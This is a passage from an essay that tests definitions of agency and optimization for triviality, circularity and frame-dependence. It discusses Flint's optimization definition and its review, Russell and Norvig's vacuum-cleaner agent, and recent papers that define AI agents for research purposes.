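| Random policy | Passes | Depends on its surroundings |
| Lookup table | Passes | Same as the policy it lists |
| Physical system it excludes | None that is easy to name | Moving billiard balls |
| Nonsense words | Circular, unless perceiving and acting are just input and output | Not circular |
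| Describe every particle | No change | The ball in the valley now fails |
| Leave the builders out | No change | The building site now fails, but isn't closed |
| Watch for decades | No change | A low satellite now passes |
| Which part is the agent? | Whatever part we choose to view as one | No general answer |

*Results of the three tests. "Passes" in the first three rows means that the system meets the definition.*

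### Curing one defect with another

These results suggest that avoiding one defect can introduce another. Let $V(s,f) = 1$ if system $s$ counts as an agent in frame $f$. To define agency without mentioning a particular frame, we could require $V(s,f) = 1$ in at least one frame, as definitions that use the phrase "can be viewed as" do. The definition is then trivial if everything counts as an agent in some frame. We could instead require $V(s,f) = 1$ in every frame, but then even humans may not count as agents, since a causal model that merges everything into one variable contains no agents. We could compromise by considering only reasonable frames, but the definition is circular if a reasonable frame is one in which real agents count as agents and nothing else does.

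Limiting the allowed goals leads to the same difficulty, because the verdict can depend on who chooses them. If an agent is any system whose policy is strictly the best for some utility function, and we allow only utility functions of room temperature, a thermostat can still pass, while a rock on the floor fails because nothing it does affects the temperature. The definition is no longer trivial, but it now excludes a smoke alarm, which would pass if we also allowed functions of whether people wake up during a fire.

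A defender of the list could say that it contains the goals that agents really want. Replacing "agents" with the nonsense word "florps" gives "the goals that florps really want", which nobody can apply without already knowing which things are florps. The defender could instead appeal to natural selection or designers' intentions, but then a system that arose by chance would have no goals. Another option is to use predictive success as the criterion, as the agent-versus-device comparison and maximum entropy goal-directedness do, but this requires choosing a baseline that a goal-based prediction must beat.

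Attempts to improve Flint's definition also have drawbacks. A later review, printed below the essay, objects that the definition covers runaway global warming and bacteria that spread an infection, which are very different risks from AI. The review defines agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any of a class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

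This requirement is meant to be much stronger, but a ball rolls to the bottom of a smooth bowl of any shape. The requirement excludes the ball only if the class contains something harder, such as a bowl with a barrier across it, so someone has to choose the class. "Without knowing" also fails the nonsense test, but this is easy to fix by requiring the system to start in the same internal state in every universe.

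The reviewer would also replace the target set with a utility function, because a set allows no degrees of success. Flint's example of a person trying to make money supports this, since there is no upper limit on a bank balance. But every policy fits some utility function, so the change would make the definition trivial again unless we also limited which functions are allowed.

### Judging a definition as research

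A failed test shows which claims a definition cannot support, though its author may never have made those claims. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It gets one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. They claim its expected score is at least as high as any other agent's, and leave the proof as an exercise.

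In that claim, "any other agent" means any rule from inputs to actions. The definition's triviality helps here, because a narrower definition would compare the vacuum cleaner with fewer alternatives. The result depends on the frame. If the cleaner loses a point for each move, it scores about 1,000 instead of nearly 2,000, because it keeps moving between two clean squares, and a cleaner that stopped would do better. But the chapter states the scoring rule, so this dependence doesn't weaken the theorem. The causal definition likewise supports a theorem about a given set of variables, whether or not it works as a general account of agency.

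A definition can also be good enough for sorting a limited range of things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) narrows the textbook definition to software systems that contain at least one AI model and take actions in an environment. The paper aims to grade such systems by the user's role, from operating the system to observing it. Its definition excludes bacteria, which would be a serious fault in biology but doesn't matter to a software developer.

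Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defends his definition by pointing to the problems it helps to organise. He writes that a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal. Today's AI agents are distinctive because they generate a course of action after receiving the goal. Foster names systems that don't do this, such as automated trading programs that execute their analysts' strategies and spacecraft that follow plans with predefined branches. The definition therefore passes the test for triviality.

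The definition is frame-dependent, however. Foster acknowledges that a foundation model, the large neural network inside such an agent, is a fixed function while it runs. If we describe the agent by that function, its policy existed before the goal arrived, as the trading program's did. But Foster is arguing that computer scientists need better ways to set budgets for such systems, oversee them and check what they do. Frame-dependence doesn't matter for that purpose, though it would if he were trying to settle which things in nature are agents. His argument would fail if existing ideas, such as the process, handled those problems equally well.

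The reviewer of Flint's essay takes a similar approach. The reviewer calls the definition a useful perspective but identifies it with the attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory, and so looks for the essay's value mainly in its applications. The reviewer examines two of these and finds both poorly justified. One is the claim that some optimizing AI systems are not agents, for which Flint's example is a tree. The reviewer's complaint concerns what the definition achieves, and would stand even if the definition passed all three tests.

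A definition that fails as a general account but might lead to a theorem seems to me to deserve limited patience, since applications may take years to appear. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' report on Long-Term Future Fund grants, *July 2021*, describes a comparable decision about Joe Collman's research on AI alignment. Collman had a promising new conceptual approach but no detailed write-up, and his earlier grants had led to limited concrete output. The fund paid for more work because high-risk research may not produce results quickly, but Adam Gleave, who wrote the entry, planned to give output more weight next time.

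Objections to definitions should be scrutinised as carefully as the definitions themselves. Filan wanted a definition that would let someone tell from a program's source code, without running it, whether the program was an optimiser. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that he knew of nobody who had developed one. He still endorsed the post but did not think it had started a fruitful public conversation. He thought any value it had came from changing how other people thought about optimisation.
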